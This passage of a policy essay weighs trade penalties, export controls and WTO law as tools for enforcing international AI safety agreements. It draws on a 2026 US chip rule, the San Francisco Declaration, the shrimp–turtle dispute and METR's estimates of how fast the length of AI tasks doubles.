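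The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export controls, had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such rentals. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Bessent's Treasury was thus tightening the chip controls while he was arranging the safety talks.

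The methods could still be useful for safety. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and treat missing information as a warning sign. The US Commerce Department can respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, which is close to the conditional market access that Trager and colleagues have in mind. A government could use the same records to ask whether a customer was training a frontier model and whether anyone had tested it. The obstacle is political, because the United States would have to apply the requirement to American customers too.

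### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, the day before the chip rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, the group for chip and AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025.

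The declaration is mainly about supply chains and theft. According to VOA, the signatories will cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technologies that could create serious national security risks. They will also work together on critical infrastructure, including ports, energy and the computer networks on which AI supply chains rely. Anews, a Turkish outlet, adds that they will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Neither account mentions model tests, reports of AI incidents or limits on what companies may train.

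Protection against theft has some value for safety, because a thief who copied a frontier model's weights could remove its safeguards, and no regulator would know who had it. But a developer could meet every condition in these accounts and still release a model that helped people build biological weapons.

The signatories would be a good starting group for a safety agreement because they include several important makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Anews. The Netherlands would be a particularly useful member because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

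Members have not gained much trust so far. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed on 15 November, and the rule announced the next day required licences for advanced chips going to both, with exceptions for certain American-linked or approved buyers. A government deciding whether to join a safety club would want more in return. China objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase of its foreign ministry, and would probably also object to a club that set safety standards without it.

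### Few governments can pressure the main developers

Only a few states are home to companies that build frontier models, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, are also the hardest to pressure. But if both agreed to a limit, it would cover most frontier development without the agreement of 190 other governments.

Without such an agreement, restraint would depend on whether anyone could impose a large enough loss on the United States or China. The United States can withhold chips from China but is already doing so. China can withhold minerals from the United States, and the US government takes that threat seriously. China has used the threat in disputes over tariffs and export controls, but has given no sign that it would use it to make American companies test their models.

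The EU could restrict American AI services, which would deprive their developers of a valuable market. But the United States has threatened tariffs over much smaller burdens, so restrictions would probably be expensive for the EU. European companies would also lose access to products they increasingly use. American negotiators would know that, on the earlier numbers, this would push the punisher's cost well above 15.

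In theory, the Netherlands and Taiwan have more power than either, because ASML makes the machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Neither government could easily use this power against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a legal basis for restricting their export, and Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence.

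The UK has much less to withhold, but it could help detect breaches. AISI has tested models from both countries, and other governments trust its methods. If a group of larger markets agreed to punish breaches, they would need a body, preferably from outside the two rival countries, that could show a model was dangerous. But AISI can do this only for models it can access, and it has struggled to keep access even to some American ones.

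### A customs officer cannot inspect training

A trade penalty can be applied only if someone can detect the breach. The forest and factory clauses in earlier agreements covered things that inspectors could see, and CFCs were shipped in cylinders that customs officers could check. AI models are trained inside data centres and customers then use them over the internet, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

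Governments would therefore have to monitor the inputs. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide completely. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures, together with the customer checks in the American rule, could show where a large training run was possible.

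They would not show what the run was for. The same chips can train a frontier model or serve an old one to millions of customers, and the American rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. Inspectors would need the data centre's logs or the developer's records to tell the difference. Dangers from a small amount of further training would also go unnoticed, since removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of the original computation.

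The chance of detecting a violation might be fairly high for a rule against very large training runs, but close to zero for a rule against particular dangerous changes to a model. A treaty that tied trade to safety would therefore do better to start with rules on very large training runs.

### WTO rules leave more room than governments might expect

A country that closed its market over another country's AI rules could face a complaint at the WTO. Members generally may not ban imports or treat similar products differently because of where they come from. WTO rules make exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided the government does not use them as disguised protectionism or discriminate without good reason. Similar exceptions apply to trade in services, which matters more for AI because most customers use models online.

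An earlier trade dispute involved a similar certification scheme. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the complainants, and had demanded almost the same programme everywhere. The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and made a serious offer to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001.

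An AI import ban could follow the same pattern. The governments imposing it would first have to seek an agreement, apply the standard to their own companies and accept other countries' laws that differed but gave equal protection. They would also need evidence that the excluded systems were dangerous, which would be easier to produce for a model that had failed a published test than for every product an engineer had designed with AI.

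Governments would probably also invoke national security. WTO rules let a member take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, including an "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that only the member can judge whether this exception applies. But in 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine ruled that it could examine whether such an emergency existed, though it accepted Russia's defence. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs.

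The United States appealed, which in practice ended the matter, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 and a ruling under appeal does not take effect. China's December 2022 WTO complaint about American chip controls has not produced a ruling.

WTO law is therefore a weaker obstacle to a safety ban than politics is. A carefully designed ban has a fair chance of being lawful, and even a poorly designed one might escape a final judgment. But a targeted country that cannot get a ruling may retaliate on its own, and the larger economy usually wins that kind of dispute.

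### Treaties take years and AI doubles in months

The UK and India opened trade talks in January 2022 and concluded them in May 2025, about 40 months later. Their agreement took effect in July 2026, about 54 months after talks began.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's results from 2019 to 2025 imply that this length doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, including those in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI's estimate is for tasks that a model completes in 80 per cent of its attempts.

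| Stage of the UK–India agreement | Length | Growth in task length at seven months per doubling | Growth at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of talks to conclusion | 40 months | About 52 times | About 1,000 times |
| Start of talks to entry into force | 54 months | About 210 times | About 11,600 times |

If the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months, models limited to one-hour tasks at the start of talks as long as the UK–India ones would be succeeded by models that could do 52-hour tasks by the end, a little more than a working week. With a doubling every four months, the tasks would be about half a year's work. The seven-month estimate better describes progress during the UK–India talks because it covers most of that period. The four-month estimate is more relevant to negotiations that start now, if the recent pace continues, which it may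 not. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly in software, so a thousandfold increase in their length does not mean a thousandfold increase in danger.

Even on the slower estimate, negotiators would be defining dangerous AI for systems that developers would replace several times before countries ratified the text. The cost of restraint may also rise during that time. If C doubles from 20 to 40 while L stays at 50, the chance of punishment needed to secure compliance doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If C reaches 60, a trade penalty of 50 cannot secure compliance even if punishment is certain.

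Export controls are much quicker than trade agreements. The November chip rule took effect three days after the government filed it, and it gave data centres that already served restricted customers 90 days to obtain licences. When the subject is narrow, governments can also negotiate treaties faster than the UK and India negotiated their trade agreement. The Montreal Protocol talks began in December 1986 and ended in September 1987.

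The Montreal Protocol allowed its members to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered as new evidence emerged. If they failed to agree, they could do so by a two-thirds vote, and the change bound every member without another round of ratification. In 1987 they had agreed to halve CFC use in industrial countries, and by 1992 they had decided to end it almost completely by 1996. An AI agreement could let its members tighten a computing threshold in the same way. They would have to do so far more often, because a given amount of CFC does the same damage every year, whereas developers keep finding ways to train a more capable model with the same computation.
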